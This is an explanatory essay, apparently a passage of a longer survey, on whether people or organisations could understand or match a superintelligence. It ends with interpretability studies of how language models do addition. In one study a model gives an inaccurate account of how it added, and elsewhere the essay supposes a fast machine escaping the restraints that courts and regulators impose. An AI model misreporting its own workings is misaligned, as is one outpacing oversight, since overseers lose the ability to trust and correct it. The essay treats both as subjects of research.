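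Patel was more interested in the software, and asked whether all people can explain what the cleverest people can. He cited a survey in which 21 to 24% of Americans fell in the lowest level of literacy, where people can't total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that for such a large group the cause is "definitely software". He compared them with a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. When Deutsch's relatives were forced to emigrate, they learned languages they had never meant to speak.

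Patel replied that identical twins who grow up in different families have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8, roughly the correlation between one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch said that correlations are everywhere, and that the real cause might be something nobody has measured, such as how adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half.

The twin figure is strong evidence that something stable separates people's scores, and Deutsch has no evidence for the unmeasured cause he suggests. But a stable difference in scores doesn't show a limit on what a low scorer could ever learn, so Patel's evidence doesn't refute Deutsch. Very little could, because if his claim that everyone is able to learn assumes that they want to enough, no failure to learn counts against it.

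### Two kinds of universality

Deutsch's position depends on two abilities, running any program and creating any explanation, which are easy to confuse. He moves from the first to the second in two sentences of his 2019 essay. He says that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other, and concludes that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", limited only by speed and memory.

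The conclusion doesn't follow, and his own views include counterexamples. A laptop is a universal computer as far as its memory allows, yet he denied in 2022 that any program then running on one could create explanations. He also told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a fully human intellect if someone rewired it neuron by neuron. So the ape's hardware is already good enough, but it lacks the program. People have a better program than apes do, but we can't tell from facts about hardware whether it is the best one possible or just the best so far on this planet.

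Deutsch's argument depends on his Popperian claim that there is only one way to create knowledge and that people already have it. This claim may be true, but it is a theory of knowledge and does not follow from Turing's work.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes the two and treats explanatory universality as still unproven. The paper expresses hope for a theory in which some minds can understand any other mind of the same "explanatory complexity class", but it leaves for future work how to define such a class and how to prove that two minds belong to it. Turing could prove his theorem because he had an exact definition of a machine, but nobody has an equally exact definition of an explainer. The paper calls a weak version of the idea "load-bearing" for interpretability, the field that tries to explain the workings of neural networks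 to people.

### Egan's notebook and Aaronson's slow motion

The science-fiction writer Greg Egan makes a version of this argument in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). He says that if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day, his 1988 Amiga could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to outside events in real time. He suspects that all minds that have mastered abstract reasoning use the same general-purpose tools, though some are faster or have more facts available. He believes that with "enough patience, and a very large notebook", people could understand whatever billion-year-old aliens had to tell them.

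One reader objected that earthworms have neurons too, so by the same argument they should be able to understand us. This isn't quite fair, since worms haven't mastered abstract reasoning, but it shows that Egan has to assume there is no further threshold beyond the one we have crossed. There are good reasons to think that nothing lies beyond universality in computation, but for understanding he has only an analogy, which he rightly presents as a suspicion.

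Scott Aaronson makes a similar case in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), an essay on why he doesn't expect superintelligent machines soon. The one idea he has "real trouble with" is that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. He compares this to expecting a computer as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond finite automata, which have a fixed number of states and no tape. A finite automaton can't check whether the brackets in a long formula pair up, because it has to keep count of the open ones and runs out of states. A tape gives the machine room to keep count. A second tape adds only speed, since one tape can do the work of two. Aaronson concludes that we could still understand history if it were shaped by a mind running ten thousand times faster than ours, but we would have to play it back "in extreme slow motion". A day of the machine's thinking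 would take one of us about 27 years.

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence (2019)* draws the opposite lesson from the same comparison. It argues that people will in practice fail to comprehend some of a superintelligence's explanations, just as a finite automaton fails on some problems, even if people and a superintelligence would be in the same class given infinite time. The two views differ on whether to count Egan's notebook. A person who works things out in their head is something like a finite automaton, while a person with unlimited paper is something like a Turing machine, and Aaronson counts the paper. His argument shows that a person could replay every step of a machine's reasoning. It doesn't show whether someone whose reasoning is mostly on paper understands it, which is the question Searle's Chinese room was meant to test.

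### Carrying out, analysing and inventing

Bostrom accepts that a person could run any computation but thinks it hardly matters. In an endnote to *Superintelligence*, he says that an average human with unlimited scrap paper and time is equivalent, by this formal standard, to any form of superintelligence. Someone with an IQ of 85 could learn to work as a Turing machine, and conceivably so could a gifted and docile chimpanzee. But that person presumably couldn't develop general relativity independently or win a Fields Medal in mathematics. So we can't learn much about what someone could understand from whether they meet this standard.

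Rule and Piantadosi go further, arguing that people can synthesise, execute and even analyse "effectively any computation". They say explicitly that calling people universal means more than saying they can follow rules. They are arguing against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who claimed that nobody can learn a fundamentally new concept. As evidence, they point out that people learn universal systems, such as programming languages, and reason about how these behave. Some of these systems have fewer than two dozen rules.

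There is much better evidence that people could execute a superintelligence's program than that they could analyse it. Consider a program that tries positive whole numbers one after another, looking for two cubes that add up to a cube, two fourth powers that add up to a fourth power, and so on for every higher power, and stops if it finds one. It is a few lines long, and a clerk could have run it by hand in 1637, when Pierre de Fermat claimed that no such case exists. Nobody knew whether the program would ever stop until Andrew Wiles proved Fermat right in the 1990s. A general ability to reason about programs didn't help much in answering that question, and Turing proved that no single method can answer it for every program.

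An explainer must also be able to invent the program, which a computer is given. Deutsch agrees that people are bad at following instructions. In *Constructor Theory* (2012), he asks whether humanity resembles a universal constructor, a machine that can bring about any physically possible change once it has the right program. He imagines a message from space with instructions and raw materials, and doubts that we would keep carrying out the instructions reliably, because "we may not want to". People are therefore worse universal machines than the formal argument supposes, though Deutsch thinks this makes them better explainers.

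One possible reply is that invention can also be reduced to following rules. A clerk can search through all programs mechanically, running the first for one step, then the first two for another step each, then the first three, and so on, so that a program that never stops can't hold up the rest. The clerk will eventually reach every program, including any that a superintelligence would have thought of. If the answer is easy to check, like the combination of a safe, the clerk will eventually find it and recognize it. Finding an answer then differs from following one only in the amount of work required, but the search would take an absurd amount of work, since there are about 10³⁰ programs just 100 binary digits long.

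When the search is for explanations, it has a worse problem than slowness. Its output would include the right theory of gravity among an enormous number of wrong ones that look equally plausible, and somebody would have to tell them apart. Deutsch would answer that people don't search like this. They guess and criticise, and every child who learns a language does so without anyone supplying the rules. This is good evidence that people can invent some procedures, but it isn't evidence that they can invent all of them.

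Another of Egan's readers gave an example from chess. The programs Chessmaster and Rybka ran on the same hardware, but Rybka was rated about 400 points higher, enough to take about ten of every eleven points between them. The whole advantage came from someone finding a better program.

### Finite heads

Deutsch accepts that brains are finite but argues that people can store information outside them, as a laptop saves files to a disk. A notebook adds storage, but it doesn't enlarge working memory, which is what a person can keep in mind at one moment. Bostrom puts human working memory at four or five chunks of information, and suggests that a machine with a larger one might intuitively grasp relationships that people can "only fumblingly handle via plodding calculation".

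Rule and Piantadosi show how people get round the limit on how much they can hold in mind at once. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at once. It can't directly form a thought that needs six, but it can group three of the symbols under one new name and three under another, and then the same thought needs only two symbols. A person who has learned what "mortgage" means no longer has to hold the loan, the house and the repayments in mind separately. They argue that learning names in this way extends what a limited mind can think.

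How much people can understand by using names that stand for simpler names depends on the subject. If each name stands for five simpler ones, nine levels of names cover 5⁹ basic symbols, or nearly two million. A student could learn the nine definitions needed in an afternoon if every level repeats one pattern. If no part repeats, the student needs 488,281 definitions, which would take more than 130 years to learn at ten a day.

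This suggests that some truths might have no explanation short enough for a person. Most long strings of digits, for example, can't be shortened much. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* binary digits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs more than ten digits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that short. When Patel asked Deutsch about problems that may be insoluble in principle, Deutsch replied with the related case of mathematical questions that no proof can decide. If the laws of physics turned out to contain a function *f* that nobody could calculate, physicists would write *f* in the equations. They would be unable to make some predictions but could still understand what *f* does and how it fits in.

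That is a fair answer for things that have no explanation, since a superintelligence couldn't explain them either. The harder cases have an explanation, but it runs to half a million parts that don't repeat. A person could check any page of it but not hold all of it in mind, as a machine with enough memory could. Deutsch would say that longer lives and faster brains will fix this too. Maybe they will, but then the claim is about what people might become.

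### McGinn's cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn defends the opposite of Deutsch's thesis. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory that it can't grasp with its ways of forming concepts. Monkeys may be able to grasp things that rats can't, and people may be able to grasp things that monkeys can't. McGinn sees no reason why other minds couldn't grasp things that people can't.

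McGinn's main example is consciousness. He argues that we know our experiences through introspection and the brain through the senses, as an object in space, but that neither shows us both. In his view, reasoning from what we observe of the brain only leads to more physical concepts, so we can't form the concept of whatever links experience to the brain. He insists that this link is natural and that a different kind of mind might find it obvious. This answers the charge of supernaturalism, because the limit he describes is in human minds and requires nothing mysterious in the world. He also meets Deutsch's demand that anyone who calls a problem insoluble explain why.

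The explanation isn't very convincing, though. Physicists reasoned from instrument readings to curved spacetime and quantum states, which resemble nothing anyone has observed, so inference can take people well beyond the kind of thing they started from. It's also hard to find evidence that an unsolved question is beyond us, because we can't tell it from one that is merely hard. Fermat's Last Theorem looked hopeless for more than 300 years before it was proved.

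The two philosophies are also less opposed than they appear. McGinn's closure applies to a type of mind with the equipment it already has for forming concepts, while Deutsch assumes that people can add to that equipment. If a surgeon fitted someone with a device that supplied the missing concepts, McGinn could say that the person now had a new type of mind, where Deutsch would see the same person using a better tool.

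### Is quality superintelligence only speed?

Bostrom thinks a quality superintelligence differs from one that is only fast, though the two might seem the same if people could follow anything given time. He separates what a system can do itself, its direct reach, from what it could do by first building something cleverer, its indirect reach. He thinks all three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach but different direct reach. People have that indirect reach too, if we can eventually build one of them. But some problems may need ideas too deep or complicated for people to discover or use effectively, and for practical purposes extra speed wouldn't solve them.

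Bostrom points out that computing power alone doesn't explain the differences between existing minds. Elephants and whales probably have more of it than we do, and people with congenital amusia can't recognise a simple tune, though the rest of their thinking is normal. He infers that particular talents need specific circuits, and that there may be talents no human has. Deutsch can accept all of this and still treat the missing circuits as missing programs.

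Better thinking is different from faster thinking. For example, to find a name in an alphabetical directory, you can read from the beginning, or you can open it in the middle, see which half the name must be in, and keep halving.

| Names in the directory | Most looks needed, reading through | Most looks needed, halving | Advantage of halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 times |
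| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 50,000 times |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 30 | about 33 million times |

Someone who checks names one by one, but reads 50,000 times faster than you, would take as long as you to search the directory of a million names. With a billion names, you would finish far sooner. Your advantage grows with the size of the directory, so no fixed increase in speed can make up for a worse method. In that sense, quality can't be reduced to speed, even though both readers eventually find the same name.

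But halving took only one sentence to describe, and the plodder could have read it too. The two would then differ only in speed, and the plodder would be faster. So the answer depends on whether people can learn the better methods. If Deutsch is right, they always can, and a quality superintelligence keeps its lead only until it has explained its methods to us. If McGinn is right about minds in general, we might never be able to learn some of those methods, however patiently it taught us. People could learn other methods in principle, but doing so would take longer than a lifetime. For those, Bostrom's distinction holds in practice whether Deutsch or McGinn is right.

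## The view that a group of people cannot stand in for a superintelligence

Some of a superintelligence's methods might take a person longer than a lifetime to learn, but a group can divide up the learning. Companies already do this, which is how several firms can release a new smartphone each year even though no engineer could design every part of one. Some people conclude that superintelligence has existed for centuries as companies, states and scientific communities, and that we already know a good deal about living with it.

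The Foresight Institute's *More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, an essay about a conference on the future of AI, argues that human societies prove superintelligence is possible because they are already examples of it. The essay is responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued at the conference that copying a human brain into a computer would yield only one human brain's worth of intelligence. It suggests putting a thousand emulated brains in a box, running them as fast as the hardware allows, giving them good ways to communicate, and trying out different forms of organisation. It argues that such a box would be a superintelligence, and adds that the scientific community's knowledge has grown exponentially over the past 500 years.

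A box of a thousand sped-up brains would probably be a superintelligence, but each brain in it would have more time to think than any member of a human society. Suppose the brains run a thousand times faster than ours. In one year, they would do as much thinking as a million ordinary people, but each brain would have a thousand years to follow up its own ideas, while each person would have only one. Actual societies show that organised people can do far more than any person alone, but not that they could match the box.

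In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) use the comparison instead to argue that today's large AI models aren't minds at all. They count markets, bureaucracies and democracies as social technologies, which coordinate people by summarizing what many of them know. For example, if frost ruins the coffee crop in Brazil, the price of coffee rises, and a café owner in Oslo who never heard about the frost buys less of it. The price leaves out nearly all the detail but keeps what the buyer needs. Farrell and colleagues think large models do something similar with text, so that a person who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants.

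Farrell and Shalizi take the idea further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. They argue that the Singularity, the supposed moment when machine intelligence transforms human life, began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution. Markets and bureaucracies have since let people solve problems together on a scale nobody could manage alone, though these systems have no real intentions.

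Markets and bureaucracies clearly handle more information than any person could, but the claim that large AI models are only another such system has become less convincing. Farrell and colleagues argued that larger versions of the same designs would not become intelligent agents, and that the models do worst in situations that are rare in or absent from their training data. AI systems have since done things that a market price cannot. They have proved theorems that nobody had proved before, and Genewein and colleagues mention AI work that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Farrell and colleagues do accept that some future machine could be a full agent, since human brains already are, so even on their view a less familiar kind of superintelligence remains possible.

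### Aircraft design and Go

Yudkowsky responds to the comparison by considering abilities one at a time. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia he helped set up, describes corporations as strongly superhuman at work that many people can do in parallel, and no better than a very good human at most other work. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010 could have done little more than pick its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. The article also cites the chess game that Garry Kasparov won against a worldwide team.

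Groups work best on tasks that divide into parts people can do separately. Aircraft engineers can agree early on how heavy an engine may be and how much thrust it must give. One team then designs the engine, another designs the wing, and each can test its own part. Go is harder to divide. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and the value of a stone depends on stones all over the board. If you gave each quarter of the board to a different expert, nobody would be in charge of a fight that ran through the middle. Arbital describes corporate strategy as closer to Go than to aircraft design, and suggests that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee.

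A group can still ask everyone for a plan and use the best one. To see how much that helps, suppose the quality of people's plans follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds score between 40 and 60.

| People who each suggest a plan | Average score of the best plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 10 | 65 |
| 100 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 82 |
| 10,000 | 89 |
| 1,000,000 | 99 |

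The first nine extra people add 15 points, and the last 990,000 add only 10. Even these figures overstate the group's ability, because they assume that people think independently and that somebody can recognise the best plan. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators at first took for a mistake. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) reports AlphaGo's estimate that a human had a one in 10,000 chance of playing this move, known as Move 37, and attributes the move to the program's practice against itself rather than to imitation of people. Among 10,000 good players, somebody might well have suggested Move 37, but the others probably would not have agreed to play it.

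AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, similarly argues that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity in Einstein's place. Nobody has tested this, and Einstein had plenty of help from society. Genewein and colleagues note that he couldn't have developed the theory if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with all the earlier science to build on. But the people who feed and educate a physicist don't do the physicist's own work. Bostrom thinks the problems that defeat large groups have many interdependent parts and no way to check each step separately. He suspects that some kinds of art, strategy and scientific discovery are like this.

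### Speed, words and minds that a firm can't rewrite

Adding people to a group doesn't make any of them think faster. If a job has 1,000 hours of work that people can divide among themselves and 20 hours of steps that they must do in order, one person needs 1,020 hours, ten people need 120, and a thousand need 21. A million people still need slightly more than 20 hours, but one person who thought a thousand times faster would finish in about one hour. AISafety.info points out that no company of any size could program an operating system in a minute or play great chess at one second a move.

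Organisations are often slower than their members. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone who steals chewing gum from Target, an American retail chain. An employee can react at once, but no faster than any other person could. The company may well have been cleverer than any individual in arranging for someone to be there who knew what to do, but those arrangements could have taken months or years.

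The members of a group also have to share ideas mostly in words, and the number of possible conversations grows much faster than the group. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a thousand people form 499,500. Connecting their brains directly might not help much. Bostrom points out that each brain represents ideas in its own way, depending on its experiences, so no simple wiring could carry a thought from one to another. Something would first have to translate the thought into a shared code, which is what language already does. A company can only add more human-sized brains, whereas a machine could enlarge a single mind, with fast connections inside it, and so solve problems that Arbital describes as needing one big brain.

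A company also can't rewrite the minds of its staff. It can train, reorganise or replace people, but most of its thinking still runs on human brains that it didn't design. According to Arbital, companies show little interest even in the improvements they could make. For example, very few run internal prediction markets, where employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time and the odds serve as a forecast. Perhaps this is because accurate forecasts embarrass overconfident managers. Outsiders also often see mistakes that a company misses, as when its share price falls promptly after it does something stupid.

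The view that a group of people cannot stand in for a superintelligence understates what groups have done for human thought. Writing, algebra and controlled experiments all changed how people reason, and societies developed them without altering anyone's brain. But every generation has to learn them again, and a human brain has to be able to learn whatever a group invents.

A reader of the AISafety.info article objects that a clever enough organisation could make many ordinary minds emulate a greater one. This is right in principle if the greater mind is a program, because the members could divide up its steps and follow the rules. But someone would have to supply the rules, and members who only follow them need not understand the result. Existing companies and governments don't work this way, so we can learn little from their record about whether such an organisation could succeed.

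### Vinge's dog

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running much faster, and then asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He called a mind like ours that only runs faster "weak superhumanity". He used "strong superhumanity" for something more than that, which he found hard to describe but thought was profoundly different.

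Even the weak kind would be formidable. Vinge compares it to a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his captors, so he has nearly two years to plan his escape for every minute that passes for them.

The answer to Vinge's question is surely no, even for a million dogs. But the example shows only that speed and numbers don't help a mind that lacks some necessary ability. Deutsch and Bostrom disagree about whether people lack one. The example can't settle that, because if Deutsch is right that the ability to explain arrives in a single jump, people already have it and dogs don't.

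Vinge adds that a dog's mind might achieve something different if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. His dog example is a good argument against relying on speed alone, but he didn't think that groups of people were limited to human-level intelligence. His list of possible routes to superhuman intelligence includes large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, and he wanted researchers to treat a team and its software as a single organism.

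### What a group can do and what it can build

Bostrom distinguishes between a system's direct reach (what it can do itself) and its indirect reach (what it could do by first building something cleverer). In 2010, playing Go better than any human was outside every company's direct reach, but it was within DeepMind's indirect reach, because DeepMind went on to build AlphaGo.

A speed superintelligence is best at directly doing tasks that require a long series of steps in order, and a collective superintelligence is best at work that can be split into parts or that needs many perspectives and skills. A quality superintelligence may have the greatest direct reach. All three have the same indirect reach, which includes what they could do by first creating other intelligences. Humans have the same indirect reach if we can ever build a superintelligence, though Bostrom expects that any of the three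 could create the others much sooner than we could.

A group of people might therefore match a superintelligence's results by building a superintelligence and asking it, but that wouldn't count as standing in for one. The interesting disagreement is about direct reach, meaning what the group could do without building one. Bostrom thinks a large enough group could count as superintelligent in this sense. He imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

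No existing organisation can be a collective superintelligence under Bostrom's definition. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* quotes his requirement that the group's performance across many very general fields vastly outstrip that of "any current cognitive system", and no current organisation can outstrip itself. Whether a group qualifies therefore depends heavily on the date used for comparison. The world's population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, the period that ended with the last ice age, and Bostrom allows that humanity today might be close to superintelligent by the standards of that time.

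It's unclear how much MegaEarth would gain from its numbers. One reader of *Superintelligence 5* points out that Athens produced Aristotle with perhaps a few hundred intellectuals, and that we don't have a thousand Mozarts now despite having far more trained composers. By this reader's count, important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The reader blames organisation, arguing that each scientist can read only so many papers, so most discoveries go unnoticed. Another reader, who had worked on graphene (a form of carbon one atom thick), answers that the easy experiments are gone. The first graphene experiments needed little more than a flake and a few wires, and each later one was much harder.

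One reader made this count, and it depends on which advances people remember as important. Genewein and colleagues cite better evidence for the general trend, an estimate that keeping computer chips improving steadily now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Whichever reader has the better explanation, a million times as many people would probably not make discoveries a million times as fast.

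### Tens of thousands of experts with the technology of 2010

Genewein and colleagues reserve "artificial superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of experts, not just individuals, at virtually everything people do. Their minimum standard for comparison is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and culture of 2010. A superintelligence must reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less, so it would have at most one calendar year to beat 100,000 working years from a group of 10,000. The group can include anyone on Earth, and if one person would do better alone, the superintelligence must beat that person's result instead.

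They fix the date because people become more capable as their tools and textbooks improve, and a group with no limit on its technology could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one. Fixing the date is meant to rule that out. In Bostrom's terms, they want to compare the machine with a group's direct reach.

The date doesn't fully separate the two kinds of reach. If someone had asked tens of thousands of experts in 2010 to beat the world Go champion, they might well have written a Go program within ten years, as a much smaller team at DeepMind did. So the group can still build narrow tools, but not the general one. This limit seems sensible, because experts ordinarily write programs for particular jobs.

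The test is also much harder for a machine to pass when the work can be divided among many people. In aircraft design, which divides well, the machine has to beat something close to the full 100,000 years of effort, while at a task that can't be divided it may only have to beat the best person available. A superintelligence has to pass at virtually all tasks, so it must outperform groups even at the tasks that suit them best.

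Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They preferred the first definition, partly because this one could be much harder to meet. Readers could also wrongly take it to mean that people would no longer matter, though people would still be needed to use the system for things they find worthwhile.

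### Copies, bandwidth and shared experience

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence, all of which grow as computers improve. Groups of people have partial substitutes for most of them.

| Advantage | Digital system | Group of people |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | Takes in information and produces results at very high rates | Members can read different books at once, but each reads at human speed |
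| Internal speed | More computing power gives faster thinking, more lines of thought at once, or both | More members give only more lines of thought |
| Memory | Can have far more working memory than a person and memorise much of the internet | Libraries hold plenty, but each member can keep only a few things in mind |
| Change of hardware | Can move to a better computer, perhaps while running | Can replace a member but can't move that member's mind |
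| Exact copying | Can make copies that keep everything the original learned, then pause and restart them | Takes years to train another expert |
| Shared experience | Copies can exchange full records of what happened and what they learned from it | Members describe their experience to one another |

Copying most obviously changes how quickly the number of researchers can grow. The number of human chip researchers took decades to grow 18-fold. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a laboratory with artificial researchers could run about 20 times as many within hours by reassigning computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. These researchers would still have to wait for physical experiments to finish, as people do.

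Copies of a neural network can share experience more directly than people can by keeping good records. A network learns through small changes to its internal numbers. If a thousand identical copies each work on a different task, a computer can average their changes and apply the result to every copy, so each benefits from the others' work. A thousand surgeons can publish papers and watch recordings of one another's operations, but each still has to practise. Machines have a milder version of this problem, because a record of someone else's decisions may not contain enough information to learn how to make them. For example, a recording shows where a surgeon cut but not what she felt as she cut.

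Greater bandwidth would also change how an organisation runs. If each manager can supervise ten people, a company with 10,000 front-line workers needs four layers of managers above them, and each layer summarises what it hears before passing it on. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an artificial chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for those layers.

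Members of a human group differ from one another, an advantage that copies of a single AI might lack. Genewein and colleagues attribute much of the intelligence of human organisations to specialists who can do things together that a uniform group can't. They leave open how far copies of one language model, given different instructions, could achieve the same effect. A thousand copies of one adviser might be little better than the original if they all overlook the same thing. But developers could train different specialists and then copy each of them, so this looks more like a design problem than a permanent limit.

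### Firms as a guide to a machine's goals

Organisations can show how a capable system goes wrong without anyone intending it. Farrell and colleagues describe how central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables. Those variables looked stable while trouble built up in the housing market, which the banks paid little attention to, and the crisis of 2008 followed. Market prices likewise leave out the harm from carbon emissions unless a government adds it with a tax. Anyone who gives a machine a numerical target faces the same difficulty, which economists and lawyers have long dealt with. Bostrom adds that more intelligence need not bring more wisdom, because an organisation could be brilliant at solving problems and still get the most important questions wrong.

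Comparing a group of people to a superintelligence is misleading when used to predict how single-mindedly a machine would pursue its goal. Arbital contrasts companies with a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A company's executives may give up profit for other things, such as staying out of prison. Tobacco companies have done great harm, but the people in them would object to being turned into paperclips. A paperclip maximiser has no such members to restrain it, and its copies could all share the same goal.

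The paperclip maximiser is single-minded because Yudkowsky and others define it that way. A real superintelligence might have several conflicting goals, or might mostly do what people ask. But a company's restraint depends on facts about its members that don't carry over to a machine, so anyone who expects a superintelligence to behave as well or as badly as a typical company needs separate evidence about the machine.

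Companies also face outside restraints that a fast machine might escape. Arbital points out that they deal with rivals, governments and trading partners whose members think as fast as their own, and who can often punish a director personally. Farrell and colleagues note that societies built many of these restraints, such as libel law and financial regulators, through long effort and repeated revision. Such institutions could also apply to AI, but they rely on people having time to notice a problem and respond. If a court took a year to reach a verdict, a machine that thought a thousand times faster than the judges would have the equivalent of a thousand years to prepare.

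## How far current AI systems work like human minds inside

Researchers can look inside an existing AI system to find the steps behind its answers, and their findings can refute some general claims. For example, if a machine does a task well by a method no person uses, doing that task well doesn't require the human method. But facts about today's systems can't show what every superintelligence must be like, especially since most of the systems in these studies are language models, which learned from human writing.

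A language model predicts the next token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a short number. It turns each token so far into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through dozens of layers, which each adjust them. After the last layer, it scores every token that could come next. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the rules for these adjustments, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the layers do.

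### Two accounts of how a model adds

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three mid-sized models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% of them right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. Each model represents a number internally as a list of values, and these lists follow a regular pattern, as if each number had a place on a straight line and on four dials that go round once every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line that winds round a dial as it rises makes a helix, so they call this pattern a generalised helix.

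To add two numbers on a dial, you turn the hand by the first and then by the second. On the dial of ten, 36 is six tenths of the way round and 59 is nine tenths. Adding them makes one and a half turns, which leaves the hand at 5.

| Dial | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position after both turns | What it tells you about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | it is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | it is a multiple of 5 |
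| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | its last two digits are 95 |

Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the dial of 100, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. They are 36 degrees apart on the dial of ten, so noise is much less likely to change the last digit. If the model could read the dial of 100 exactly, it would not need the other dials. It would still need the straight line to separate 95 from 195, which have the same position on all four dials. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use dials because a line alone would be too inaccurate, and they compare this to people's preference for decimal digits over slide rules.

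A model can contain a pattern that doesn't affect its answers, so the researchers also tested whether GPT-J uses the helix. They gave the model a different sum, such as 12 + 59, and partway through replaced its list for 12 with the one the helix predicts for 36. This raised the model's score for 95, the answer to 36 + 59. At the layer where each substitution worked best, the helix's list had 86% of the effect of substituting the model's real list for 36, while a list predicted by a smooth curve with the same number of terms had 37%.

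That is good evidence that the helix matters for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the layers in GPT-J that build the helix for the answer, but couldn't isolate the calculation that combines the two numbers. The helix also explains less of what Llama does than of what GPT-J does, and it fits some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, less well than a general-purpose statistical summary.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the sum 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. They trained a partial stand-in for the model from 30 million "features", each of which becomes active for something that a person can often name, such as a number ending in 9. They then followed which features set off which others, and found two paths running side by side:

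- The rough path combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and gives "the sum is near 92".
- The exact path looks only at the last digits. One feature becomes active when a number ending in 6 meets a number ending in 9, and it leads to "the sum ends in 5".

Together, the two paths give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. Children learn at school to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Both methods rely on a memorised table of one-digit sums, but the model uses its rough path instead of carrying.

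When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But it had actually used the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating human explanations, but learned to add through training that improved its answers. So nobody can find out which steps a model takes just by asking it. A wrong description doesn't prove that a mind is inhuman, though, since most cyclists can't correctly explain how they stay upright.

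The last-digit feature also works outside arithmetic questions. In one test, the model had to complete a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the feature for adding 6 and 9 helped the model predict 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the feature adds the last digits.

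### How much the method depends on training

Later studies support the main findings about addition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* relied on a trained stand-in, which might have introduced features of its own, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found the same kinds of feature in individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies 28 neurons in a single layer of that model that add two numbers using periodic patterns like the dials. Llama also uses its base-ten addition for cyclical things such as months. A dial with twelve positions would suit months better, so the model seems to have reused a method it already had, as people often do.

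Models don't all end up with the same method, though. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that periodic patterns appear in every language model it examined, but that their finer structure depends on the training data, the network's design, how text is split into tokens and the algorithm that adjusts the network during training. When researchers trained models only on addition, whether the patterns appeared depended on how the text was split. If such small choices can change how a model adds, even models of the same general type don't have to use the same steps as one another, let alone as humans.

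The same choices can also make a machine work more like a schoolchild. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small network that learned to multiply four-digit numbers. The researchers put a space before each digit of the answer, and the network learned to use the space to hold the amount carried into that digit, much as a pupil writes a small 1 above the next column. According to the paper, larger models' training data never forced them to learn to carry systematically. They may still keep track of the amount carried, however. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that when language models add several numbers, their internal lists form a cluster for each digit of the answer, and each cluster divides further according to the amount carried in.

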